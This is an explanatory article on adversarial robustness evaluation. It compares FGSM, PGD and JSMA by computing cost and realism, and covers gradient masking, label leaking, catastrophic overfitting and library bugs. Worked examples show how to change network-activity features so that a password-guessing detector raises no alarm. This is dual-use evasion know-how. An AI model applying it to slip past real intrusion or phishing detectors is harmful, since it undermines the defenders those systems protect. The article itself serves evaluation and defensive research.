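# Computing cost and realism of adversarial attacks in robustness evaluation

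## What a robustness evaluation measures

A robustness evaluation tests how a machine-learning model behaves when someone deliberately alters its inputs. The evaluator takes a set of test inputs, runs an attack (a procedure that searches for changes that make the model err), and counts how many inputs the model still gets right. Engineers run these tests on image recognisers, malware scanners, spam filters and the intrusion-detection systems that guard company networks and power grids.

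A model's robustness score depends heavily on the attack used to test it. Some attacks finish almost at once and change every number in the input a little, while others work step by step and change only a few numbers. Computing time is limited, so the evaluator has to choose between them. Some security researchers favour the slower, more selective attacks, which they consider closer to what a real attacker would do.

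### A detector with four features

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, the features, and returns one label from a fixed set. Suppose a company trains one to spot password-guessing on its network. Each record describes one machine's activity over a minute with four features, all scaled between 0 and 1: the share of logins that failed (x₁), the rate of new connections (x₂), the average session length (x₃) and the volume of data sent (x₄). The classifier computes a score, z = 4x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃ + x₄ − 3, and turns it into a probability that the record is malicious, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If p exceeds one half, the classifier raises an alarm.

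For example, the record x = (0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.4) describes a real password-guessing attempt. Its score is 0.5, so p is about 0.62 and the alarm goes off.

The loss measures how wrong an output is, given the correct label. For a malicious record the loss is −ln p, which is 0.47 here and grows as p falls. Training adjusts the weights (the 4, 2, −1 and 1 in the score) to lower the loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to raise it. To choose the change, the attack uses the gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes as each feature changes. The gradient here is roughly (−1.51, −0.76, +0.38, −0.38), so lowering the share of failed logins raises the loss fastest.

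An attacker could move all four features by 0.1, each in the direction that raises the loss, giving (0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3), or lower only the share of failed logins, from 0.6 to 0.4. Either change brings the score to −0.3 and p to 0.43, so no alarm sounds. The first is a dense perturbation, which changes all or nearly all features. The second is a sparse perturbation, which changes only a few features, each by any amount. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) is a single-step attack that computes the gradient once and makes dense changes. The Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA) is an iterative attack that makes sparse changes, recomputing its direction after each one until the label flips or it reaches a limit.

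Either altered record is an adversarial example only if its correct label is still "malicious", and the arithmetic does not determine that label. If the record shows fewer failed logins because the intruder has stopped guessing passwords, the detector is right not to flag it.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after an attack has tried to change its predictions. If a model classifies 950 of 1,000 inputs correctly and an attack then makes it misclassify 350 of those, its accuracy on unaltered data is 95% and its robust accuracy is 60%. Random noise would be a poor substitute for the attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, while a deliberate search may find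 it directly.

### Measuring the size of a change

Most attacks work under a limit on how far they may move the input, measured by some distance metric. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three in common use. The ℓ0 norm, which is not strictly a norm, is the number of features that changed. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest change to any single feature. For the change (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0), the ℓ0 norm is 2, the ℓ2 norm is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, and the ℓ∞ norm is 0.4.

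The two changes that silenced the detector compare as follows:

| Change to the record | ℓ0 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense: (−0.1, −0.1, +0.1, −0.1) | 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Sparse: (−0.2, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Whether the sparse or the dense change is smaller depends on the norm. The sparse change is smaller under ℓ0, the dense change is smaller under ℓ∞, and the two are the same size under ℓ2. An evaluator who calls an attack's changes "small" is therefore relying on a particular norm.

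Researchers limit the size of a perturbation because they assume that small changes leave the correct label unchanged. This assumption is reasonable for photographs, though Carlini and Wagner decline to say which norm best matches human perception. In other domains, a size limit can be the wrong constraint. Carlini and colleagues suggest that ℓ0 may suit tasks with yes-or-no features, and observe that malware need not stay close to the original file as long as it still does its damage and evades the detector.

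### What the attacker knows, may change and wants

A threat model specifies the assumptions about the attacker under which a robustness claim is supposed to hold. Carlini and colleagues divide it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They consider it necessary for scientific work, because without one either no experiment could contradict the claim or almost any could.

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015), which introduced JSMA, orders attackers' goals from lowering the model's confidence, to causing any wrong label, to forcing one chosen label on one chosen input. Against the password detector, the intruder wants malicious records to pass as benign and gains little from having benign records flagged as malicious.

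The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) gives the current official terms for how much an attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and can at most send inputs and read the answers. A gray-box attacker falls in between. White-box access is a strong assumption that evaluators make to test the worst case. Secrecy gives less protection than one might expect. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) saw only the labels that a remotely hosted digit recogniser returned. They trained a substitute model on those labels, attacked the substitute with FGSM, and found that the remote model misclassified 84.24% of the resulting images.

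Capabilities cover what the attacker may alter and by how much. Most studies let the attacker directly change values in feature space, the numbers that the model takes as input. Real attackers work in problem space, with the files, network traffic or road signs from which software computes those numbers. For example, an intruder can't directly set "share of failed logins" to 0.4, but has to send traffic from which the monitoring software will compute that value.

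### Why a failed attack proves little

Once the threat model is fixed, robustness can be defined exactly as the highest loss that any permitted change to a test input could produce, averaged over all test inputs. Computing this exactly is usually infeasible, as Carlini and colleagues explain, so evaluators run an attack and use what it finds. An attack that succeeds produces an adversarial example, but one that fails doesn't prove that none exists, because it is only one search with one set of settings.

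Defensive distillation, the standard cautionary case, trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. It cut the success rate of the attacks then available from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built stronger attacks, one for each of the L0, L2 and L∞ norms, and succeeded on 100% of the images they tried. The defended network still had adversarial examples, which the earlier attacks had failed to find.

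Gradient masking is a common cause of such false comfort. It occurs when some property of the model makes its gradients useless to an attack without removing the errors. Suppose the engineers round the password detector's p to 0 or 1 before the detector reports it. The loss is now flat almost everywhere, so the gradient there is zero and gives an attack that follows it no direction in which to change the input, even though the detector still misses the record (0.4, 0.5, 0.3, 0.4).

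An evaluator can test an attack by running it on a model known to have adversarial examples. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, build such a model by keeping all but the last layer of the defended network and training a new last layer that is guaranteed to give a different label to at least one point within the permitted distance. If the original attack finds no such point, its failure on the real model is not evidence that the defense works. The original evaluations of eleven out of thirteen published defenses failed this check. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defenses, and stronger attacks broke the other two. Zimmermann and colleagues note that a defense may still be robust if its evaluation fails the check.

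### How "costlier" became "more realistic"

Papernot and colleagues introduced JSMA in 2015 and reported that it could get images of handwritten digits classified as any chosen wrong class 97.10% of the time, while changing 4.02% of the features on average. They described the computation required as "modest", at under a second per image. The following year, Papernot and colleagues compared JSMA with FGSM in their black-box study. They wrote that FGSM suits crafting many examples quickly but makes relatively large changes that may be easier to detect, while JSMA makes smaller changes but requires more computation. The two descriptions are compatible because a modest amount of computation can still be more than FGSM's single gradient requires.

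Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) put the comparison in its current form in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*. They wrote that FGSM is efficient but perturbs the entire input, while JSMA modifies fewer features but requires more computation. They made no claim about realism, and in the same passage they said that they set aside the functionality and utility of the attacks to study a worst case.

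Anthi, Williams and colleagues (2020) introduced realism as a consideration in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Cybersecurity Defences in Industrial Control Systems*, a study of intrusion detection for a power grid. They also call FGSM faster, but add that JSMA "represents more realistic attacks as it progressively alters a small percentage of features". They argue that JSMA also gives an adversary finer control over what share of features to change and by how much. Both points describe how the algorithm operates and don't establish whether a power grid could produce the altered records. Their experiments used only JSMA, so they offer no measured comparison with FGSM.

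*Statistical Detection of Adversarial examples in Blockchain-based Federated Forest In-vehicle Network Intrusion* (2022), a study of intrusion detection inside vehicles, repeats this account's claim that JSMA requires significant computation. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) still uses JSMA to produce its altered inputs.

Some evidence supports the inference that sparse changes are realistic. Grosse and colleagues used a statistical distance called maximum mean discrepancy to measure how far sets of altered digit images lay from the training data. Unaltered images scored 0.105. JSMA, which changed about 20 of 784 pixels, scored 0.14, while FGSM scored between 0.281 and 0.603 depending on its strength, so the sparse changes kept the images statistically closer to the training data. But plain blurring scored 1.021, further away than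 either attack, even though any badly focused camera can produce a blurred image. An image's distance from the training data therefore doesn't establish whether it could occur in practice.

### The claims to test

The usual argument for JSMA depends on three claims that can be true or false independently: sparse attacks require more computation, sparse inputs are more realistic, and realistic inputs make an evaluation more valid.

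The claim about computing cost needs a unit and a fair comparison. A convenient unit is the query, one forward or one backward pass through the model. Comparing JSMA with FGSM is not enough to isolate the effect of sparsity, because JSMA is iterative and sparse while FGSM is single-step and dense. Any difference in computation might come from the repetition rather than the sparsity. Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) takes repeated gradient steps within a size limit and is normally dense. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) describes PGD as computationally demanding because it is iterative. Carlini and colleagues list JSMA among the "relatively simple and efficient attacks" and describe running gradient-based attacks for many iterations as slower. JSMA can therefore be considered computationally demanding relative to FGSM but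 not relative to PGD.

An adversarial input is valid if it satisfies the rules of its domain, such as data types, ranges and relations between features. It is realistic if it is valid, an attacker could produce it as a real object, and it still serves the attacker's purpose. Changing only a few features guarantees neither. The power-grid records that Anthi and colleagues used have 128 features, including voltages, currents and the impedances that relays derive from the two. If an attack alters one current but not the matching voltage and impedance, the record becomes inconsistent, even though the perturbation has an ℓ0 norm of 1. Real attackers also do not always limit themselves to a few features. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that the system had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used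 simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring, and blurring changes nearly every pixel in the area where it is applied.

Whether realism makes an evaluation more valid depends on the question the evaluation is meant to answer. A company that wants to know whether intruders can get past its detector learns little from records that no network could generate. Someone who wants the worst case may accept impossible inputs on purpose, as Grosse and colleagues did. Carlini and colleagues defend norm-limited tests because a model that fails one will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions too, although passing does not establish robustness under those conditions. That prediction is doubtful for a power grid or a network, where every adversarial example the attack finds may break a rule that real data obey. A realistic attack can also be weak, in which case the evaluator reports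 a misleadingly high robust accuracy, as happened with defensive distillation.

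## Running a single-step attack

FGSM takes little compute because it treats the loss as linear over the whole distance that the attack may move the input. One gradient is enough to find the worst permitted change if the loss is linear, but if it curves, FGSM can miss adversarial examples that a longer search finds. Engineers can train a model, usually by accident, on which FGSM misses nearly all adversarial examples.

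### Deriving FGSM

Let L(x) be the loss on an input x with n features, and let g₁, …, gₙ be the entries of its gradient. For a small change δ, the loss is approximately

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ.

Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, each feature may move by up to ε whatever the others do, so the attacker can maximise the terms one at a time. The product gᵢδᵢ is largest when the feature moves by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign. Doing this for every feature gives

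x′ = x + ε · sign(g),

with a predicted rise in loss of ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced FGSM with this argument. The derivation also explains why the change is dense. An ℓ∞ limit counts only the largest change, so leaving a feature alone saves nothing, and FGSM moves every feature whose gradient is not exactly zero. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives the dense change that silenced the password detector.

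The attack takes two queries, a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient. Checking whether the label flipped takes a third. The count doesn't depend on the number of features, because one backward pass computes the whole gradient. FGSM remains in use because it needs so little computation. For example, *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) uses it as the main gradient-based robustness test in an auditing task for AI agents.

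### Moving a hundred features or one

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that FGSM works because many small changes add up. If a linear model has n weights of average size m, a step of ε in every feature moves the score by εmn. The change in score grows with the number of features, while the ℓ∞ norm of the change to the input stays at ε.

A sparse change can move a model's score as much as a dense one if the model relies heavily on a few features. Suppose a linear model has 100 features, one with a weight of 5 and 99 with a weight of 0.1. Increasing every feature by 0.1 raises the score by 1.49, of which 0.5 comes from the heavily weighted feature and 0.99 from the rest. Increasing only the heavily weighted feature by 0.3 raises the score by 1.5. The dense change has an ℓ0 norm of 100, an ℓ2 norm of 1 and an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1, while the sparse change has norms of 1, 0.3 and 0.3, respectively.

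Both changes come from the same gradient. Once the attacker has it, finding the largest entry requires no further passes through the model, so on this model the sparse attack needs as many queries as the dense one. Any extra computation must come from something other than the small number of features changed.

The number of features an attacker must change depends on how the weight is distributed. If the same total weight of 14.9 were spread evenly, each feature would have a weight of 0.149. The dense step would still move the score by 1.49, but changing one feature from 0 to 1, its whole range, would move the score by only 0.149, so the attacker would have to change ten features.

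### Steps and features are separate choices

An attack designer chooses how many steps to take and how many features to change, and any pairing is possible:

| | Nearly all features | Few features |
|---|---|---|
| **One step** | FGSM | One-step Sparse-PGD |
| **Many steps** | PGD | JSMA, Sparse-PGD with 20 steps |

Sparse-PGD adapts PGD to limit how many input features can change. Comparing FGSM with PGD shows the effect of taking repeated steps, and comparing PGD with an iterative sparse attack shows the effect of sparsity. The usual comparison of FGSM with JSMA can't separate these effects because the two attacks differ in both respects.

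*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) established PGD as the standard iterative attack and described FGSM as a one-step scheme for the same maximisation. PGD usually starts from a random point within the limit. At each step it computes the gradient, moves every feature by a small step size α in the direction of the gradient's sign, and pulls back any feature that has gone beyond ε. The evaluator can repeat the run from several random starts and keep the worst result. With K steps and R starts, computing the gradients takes 2KR queries.

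Mądry and colleagues measured how much the extra queries strengthened the attack on two models they had trained to resist PGD. One classified handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), and the other sorted small colour photographs into ten classes (CIFAR-10).

| Attack | Queries for gradients, per input | Accuracy, digits | Accuracy, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2 | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 14 | – | 50.0% |
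| PGD, 20 steps | 40 | – | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 80 | 93.2% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps | 200 | 91.8% | – |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 1,600 | 90.4% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 4,000 | 89.3% | – |

On the photographs, testing with FGSM alone would have overstated robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points. On the digits, the error was about six points, and removing it took 2,000 times as many queries. Both models were among the most robust of their time, so these gaps are small compared with those for models trained against a single-step attack.

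### Why one step fails on a curved loss

On a linear model, the gradient has the same signs everywhere, so recomputing it after each small step, as PGD does, leads to the same point as FGSM if the steps reach that far. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that FGSM is exact for logistic regression, the kind of model used in the password detector. On a model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, a step of 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

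When the loss is curved, the slope at the starting point can send a single-step attack in the wrong direction. Suppose an attacker may move one feature by up to 0.1 in either direction, and moving it by δ gives a loss of 0.5 + δ − 400δ³. A two-class model errs once the loss exceeds ln 2, about 0.69. At δ = 0 the slope is +1, so FGSM raises the feature by 0.1. The loss falls to 0.2, and the model becomes more confident in the right answer. PGD with small steps from the same point climbs to δ ≈ 0.03 and stops at a loss of 0.52. Lowering the feature by 0.1 would cause an error, with a loss of 0.8. PGD finds this error if it starts at δ = −0.05, where the slope is negative and PGD therefore lowers the feature. About 36% of random starts lead there, so ten starts would miss the error only about 1% of the time.

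*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested FGSM's assumption that a network is roughly linear near the input. It found that an input and its FGSM version do not lie in the same linear region, and that the networks were less linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones. This is evidence against linearity as the explanation for adversarial examples, but FGSM still works on undefended networks, where the gradient at the original input is often a good enough guide. With a step of 0.1, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate of a CIFAR-10 network to 87.15%.

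Repeating the attack step helps only if the steps together can cover the permitted distance. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, attacked a neural network that detects phishing links and averaged its accuracy over perturbation limits from 0 to 0.30. The average was 0.610 under FGSM and 0.725 under PGD, which made the single-step attack look stronger. They traced this to PGD's step size. Their default was ten steps of 0.01, which cannot move a feature by more than 0.10, while FGSM moved every feature by the full limit. An evaluator who finds PGD weaker than FGSM should check the settings before drawing conclusions about the model.

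### Label leaking

The most misleading single-step results come from adversarial training, in which engineers attack the model during training and teach it the correct labels for the altered inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM for this because it was fast. The training cut their digit classifier's error rate on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%.

Two years later, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied the method to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Their FGSM-trained network classified 76.6% of unaltered images correctly and 88.7% of images that FGSM had altered by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. The attack made the network more accurate, which robustness can't explain.

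Kurakin and colleagues called the effect label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, and a single step leaves a simple, predictable pattern in the image. A network trained on many such images can learn to identify the label from the pattern. They recommended single-step attacks that do not use the correct label, such as one that pushes the image towards the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability. When they trained and tested with that attack, the anomaly disappeared, and accuracy was 77.3% on unaltered images and 73.4% on altered ones.

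The remedy was incomplete. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) observed the same effect even when the attack did not use the correct label, and suggested that after such training a step along the gradient may lower the loss, as in the one-feature example above.

Training on an attack that doesn't use the correct label also failed to make the model robust. Kurakin and colleagues trained a network on the least-likely-class attack and tested it with changes of up to 16 brightness levels. Its accuracy was 73.9% under the single-step version of the attack, compared with 29.5% for an ordinary network. Under the iterative version, its accuracy was 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for the ordinary network.

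### Gradient masking

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues explained this gap in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017). Training against a single-step attack can reach a low loss in two ways. The model can become robust to every permitted change, or its loss can become so sharply curved around each input that a single gradient no longer points towards the harmful changes. The training loss does not show which of these has happened.

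Tramèr and colleagues tested a network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained. The single-step attack produced an error rate of 26.6%. They then used half of the permitted distance for a random step, computed the gradient there, and used the other half to follow it. This raised the error rate to 64.8% within the same distance limit and with still only one gradient computation. An attack with two gradient steps and no random step reached 58.3%, so a random direction was more useful near the original image than the model's own gradient. Even changes computed on a different, undefended network caused more errors (36.3%) than the original single-step attack. An attacker with full access to the model should do at least as well as one without it, so this result is a strong sign of gradient masking.

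On average, this network's gradients were larger than those of the undefended version, whereas the password detector that rounds its output has zero gradients. Masking can therefore come from a flat loss or a jagged one, and checking that the gradient is not zero rules out only a flat loss.

Decision-tree models, which are common in security software, have outputs that change only when a feature crosses a threshold and are flat everywhere else. Rajhans and Khawarev attacked a tree-based phishing detector with a method that estimates gradients from small changes to the input. The detector's accuracy averaged 0.980 across the attack limits tested, almost the same as on unaltered data. A random search that used no gradients lowered the average to 0.362.

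Iterative attacks can fail for the same reason. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tested paper-ballot classifiers with a perturbation limit large enough for the attack to replace any image entirely, which should reduce accuracy to 0%. An iterative attack still left one network with 16% accuracy. On another network, only FGSM reached 0%.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong, Rice and Kolter's *Fast is better than free* (2020) gave the name "catastrophic overfitting" to the extreme case, where a model trained on FGSM still resists FGSM but loses all robustness to PGD. A CIFAR-10 network trained on plain FGSM correctly classified 85.18% of unaltered images but 0.00% of images attacked by PGD with 50 steps and ten random starts. Starting each training attack from a random point raised the PGD figure to 44.01%, and then using a slightly larger step raised it to 46.06%. Training on seven-step PGD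 gave 50.69% but took 69 minutes instead of 12.

The random start did not reliably prevent the collapse, which returned when Wong and colleagues doubled the step size. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) doubled the permitted change to 16/255 and found that training on FGSM with a random start reached 22.24%, compared with 30.65% for training on ten-step PGD. It attributed the benefit of the random start to smaller changes on average, for which the straight-line approximation is more accurate.

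The collapse can be abrupt, and a weak attack can miss it. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, retrained a network on FGSM and saw its accuracy under ten-step PGD fall from 45% to 0.5% in a single pass through the training data. Checkpoints saved every 25 batches showed that most of the fall took only 75 batches. During the collapse, accuracy rose on unaltered images and under FGSM. Accuracy under three-step PGD also rose, reaching 86%, so that test gave no warning either. Ten-step PGD detected the collapse in most runs, but in one run accuracy under ten-step PGD stayed high on the validation images while robustness on the test images disappeared.

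Researchers still disagree about the cause. Pan found that the model's weights could move from the robust state to the collapsed one while the training loss changed by no more than 7.5%, so the loss did very little to keep them in the robust state. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) argues that the model learns the attack's pattern as it would learn a backdoor trigger, a planted signal that switches it to a particular output. Kurakin and colleagues explained label leaking in a similar way. Pan's account is compatible with the backdoor account because it describes how the weights move rather than what the model learns.

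This collapse does not always happen. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) found that fine-tuning a pretrained network with FGSM remained stable up to a limit of 12 brightness levels in one set of tests. Training from scratch with FGSM at a limit of 8 left the network with almost no robustness to PGD.

Single-step sparse attacks also fail, so dense changes are not the cause. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) trained a CIFAR-10 network on one-step Sparse-PGD. The network correctly classified 77.5% of unaltered images and 90.4% of images altered by that attack, but 0.0% under a strong combination of sparse attacks. Training with 20 steps raised the last figure to 36.2%. Scaling down the one-step changes never brought accuracy below 69.1%, which suggests that the attack changed the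 wrong features rather than changing the right ones too much.

This result is evidence that sparsity does increase the computation an attack needs on curved models. One gradient identified the best feature to change on the linear model above, but finding the best set of features on a neural network may take several rounds of changes. Zhong and colleagues state that strong sparse attacks need more steps than attacks under the other norms.

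Training against an attack with more steps does not guarantee robustness either. *Mind the box* (2021) trained a network on a ten-step attack that changed only 1% of the features at each step. The network resisted that attack but failed completely against a stronger one with 100 steps.

### What FGSM is still good for

An FGSM test is informative when the model fails it. If FGSM lowers accuracy to 20%, a stronger attack under the same limit will leave it at 20% or lower, provided that the correct labels have not changed. Two queries per input are then enough to reject the model. Passing is weak evidence of robustness unless the model is linear, and it is weakest when the engineers trained the model on single-step attacks. The test does not show whether the altered inputs could exist outside feature space.

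FGSM is also useful against a model whose gradients the attacker cannot compute. The attacker can run it on a substitute model instead, as in the attack on a remote digit recogniser. Kurakin and colleagues took images that fooled one ImageNet network and measured how many also fooled another. The share was 47% to 59% for FGSM, 30% to 46% for its iterative version and 9% to 15% for the iterative attack towards the least likely class. They suggested that iterative attacks tailor their changes too closely to one network for those changes to fool another.

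The largest remaining use of single-step attacks is in training. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty training methods on the same network and data. The best single-step methods, which add safeguards against collapse, trained in 43 to 49 minutes and kept about 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. The best PGD-based method reached 50.49% in 117 minutes, and plain FGSM training reached 37.28%. Pan and Yao kept the version of each model that did best under ten-step PGD during training, which let them discard any version that had already collapsed, so even the plain FGSM figure depended on an iterative attack.

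## Running a saliency-map attack

JSMA recomputes its direction before every change to the input, so it needs more queries than FGSM's two or three. On the digit images that Papernot and colleagues used, an efficient implementation needs about 49 queries for an average successful attack, roughly as many as PGD with 24 steps. JSMA is known for being slow largely because it searches over pairs of features, whose number grows with the square of the input size, and because some software computes gradients the attack doesn't need.

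### One step of the attack

JSMA is usually used to make a neural network assign one particular wrong label, the target. The network computes a score, called a logit, for each class, and its last layer, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. The attack starts from the Jacobian, a matrix with one row for each class and one column for each input feature. Each entry is the rate at which the row's logit changes as the column's feature changes.

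The attack reduces each column to two numbers. For feature i, aᵢ is the rate for the target's logit, and bᵢ is the sum of the rates for all the other logits:

aᵢ = ∂Zₜ/∂xᵢ and bᵢ = Σ_{j≠t} ∂Zⱼ/∂xᵢ

If aᵢ is positive and bᵢ is negative, raising feature i raises the target's logit and lowers the sum of the other logits. The feature's saliency is then aᵢ × |bᵢ|, and otherwise it is zero. The saliency map lists these values for all features. An attack that lowers features uses the same map with both sign conditions reversed.

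Very few features meet both conditions alone, so JSMA scores every pair of features and picks the pair with the highest score. Papernot and colleagues give an example with two pixels. The first, with a = 5 and b = 0.1, fails because raising it slightly also raises the total output for the other classes. Raising the second slightly lowers the target class's output, so it fails too, with a = −0.5 and b = −6. Their sums, α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, meet both conditions and give a score of −αβ = 26.55. Larger groups would let more features compensate for each other, but there are far more groups to score.

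The attack then changes both features by a fixed amount and runs the model again. It stops if the model outputs the target label, if it has changed the maximum number of features, or if it has no features left to change. Otherwise it computes a new Jacobian and repeats the step. The attack searches an explicit list of features, so an evaluator can remove from it those that an attacker could not alter.

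JSMA never reverses a change, so it often alters more features than necessary. Carlini and Wagner compared it with their own L0 attack, which starts by allowing every pixel to change and then rules out the least useful ones. Their attack changed 16 pixels on average to get a digit classified as a randomly chosen wrong one, while JSMA changed 56. JSMA's success rate also dropped sharply when they removed the pair search. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* nevertheless describes a version that adds one feature at a time.

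The password detector shows how the pair rule works on a small input. If the target is "benign", with probability 1 − p, the gradient of that probability is proportional to (−4, −2, +1, −1). If the attack may only raise features, no pair qualifies, because session length (+1) can at best cancel data volume (−1). If it may only lower them, it picks failed logins and connection rate. Setting both to 0 takes the detector's score from 0.5 to −2.9, but any score below 0 avoids the alarm. Lowering both by 0.2 would be enough, giving −0.7, and so would lowering failed logins alone by 0.2.

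### Choosing the two settings

The evaluator sets θ (the change to each selected feature) and Υ (the maximum share of features the attack may change). Most software calls Υ "gamma".

Papernot and colleagues used θ = +1 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, so every selected pixel went to full intensity. They chose this value because smaller or negative ones made the attack change more pixels. Lowering pixels instead of raising them also cut the success rate from 97.1% to 64.7%. They set the limit Υ to 14.5%, which allows 56 steps and changes to 112 pixels, because a higher limit barely increased success.

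The paper also tested whether people could still read the altered digits. Participants correctly named 95.3% of unaltered digits, about 90% of those with up to 14.29% of pixels changed, and 71% of those with more pixels changed. These results give some justification for using the limit on digit images, but not on network records or malware.

The defaults in two widely available attack libraries, CleverHans and torchattacks, differ from the original settings and from each other:

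| Source | θ | Maximum share of features | Maximum steps on a digit image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | 1 | 14.5% | 56 |
| CleverHans | 1 | 100% | 392 |
| torchattacks | 1 | 10% | 40 |

A smaller θ spreads the change over more features. *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (Wiyatno and Xu, 2018) tested a variant that considers every class as a target and can raise or lower features. With θ = 1, it changed 14.9 pixels per digit on average, with an ℓ2 norm of 3.04. With θ = 0.1 and a limit of 0.5 on the change to any pixel, it changed 31.5 pixels, but the ℓ2 norm fell to 1.71.

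In the two libraries, lowering θ also limits the total change to each feature. The original algorithm can select a pixel repeatedly until it reaches 0 or 1, whereas both libraries remove a feature after one use. This makes no difference when θ = 1, but when θ = 0.1 no feature can move by more than 0.1, and the attack is weaker than the evaluator may realise.

Other problems appear on small inputs or with unusual settings. When no pair of features meets the sign conditions, neither library stops. Both take the maximum of a table of zeros, so they normally change the first feature, whether or not that helps. If θ is negative, the CleverHans code selects features to lower but then subtracts the negative θ, which raises them. If the evaluator specifies no target, torchattacks uses the next class number, modulo 10. On a detector with classes 0 and 1, it therefore gives every class 1 record the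 nonexistent target 2.

Such faults can change a robustness score substantially. A bug report on GitHub describes an attack collection whose JSMA succeeded 72.3% of the time when it could change 10% of the pixels, while the CleverHans version succeeded 95% of the time on the same network.

### Where the computation goes

Successful attacks in the original experiments changed an average of 4.02% of the 784 pixels, or about 32 pixels. At two pixels per step, that takes about 16 steps. Each step needs a forward pass, some gradients and a search over pixel pairs.

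The first search covers 784 × 783 / 2 = 306,936 pixel pairs. Each later search covers slightly fewer because the attack drops the pixels it has used, so it scores about 4.7 million pairs over 16 steps. Scoring a pair takes about six arithmetic operations, so one search takes about 1.8 million. A forward pass through the digit network takes about 2.3 million multiplications, so the pair search does not take much computation on images this small. Even so, Papernot and colleagues found that building the saliency map was the slowest part of their code.

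Doubling the number of features roughly quadruples the number of pairs:

| Input | Features | Pairs in one step | Memory for a full table of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-grid record | 128 | 8,128 | 66 kB |
| MNIST digit | 784 | 306,936 | 2.5 MB |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 3,072 | 4.7 million | 38 MB |
| ImageNet photograph, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 11.3 billion | 91 GB |
| ImageNet photograph, 299 × 299 | 268,203 | 36 billion | 288 GB |

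Carlini and Wagner put the work per step for the largest of these images at 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, which corresponds to counting each pair twice. They considered this amount of work inherent to JSMA and recorded the attack as failing on every ImageNet image.

The memory requirement is easier to avoid than the arithmetic. CleverHans builds the full table, with one row and one column for every feature, but a program could score the pairs in blocks and keep only the best pair. It would still need about 200 billion operations per step on the largest images. A modern graphics processor can do these in a fraction of a second, but an attack on one image may take hundreds of steps.

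The pair search takes very little compute for a record with 128 features. The argument that JSMA needs a lot of compute comes from experience with images, and it hardly applies to intrusion detectors with around a hundred features.

### Two gradients are enough

A backward pass computes the gradient of a single number, so computing the full Jacobian usually takes one pass per class, or 10 for digits and 1,000 for ImageNet. But for a fixed target, the saliency map uses only aᵢ and bᵢ. Because the sum of derivatives is the derivative of the sum, a program can add the other logits together and compute every bᵢ in one backward pass. A second backward pass computes every aᵢ from the target logit.

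CleverHans and torchattacks both compute a gradient for every class, although two backward passes would give the same final numbers. CleverHans then adds together all the gradients except the target's, while torchattacks adds them all and subtracts the target's.

For a 16-step attack, counting one forward pass per step and a last one to check the label, the difference is as follows:

| Classes | Queries with the full Jacobian | Queries with two gradients |
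|---|---|---|
| 10 | 177 | 49 |
| 100 | 1,617 | 49 |
| 1,000 | 16,017 | 49 |

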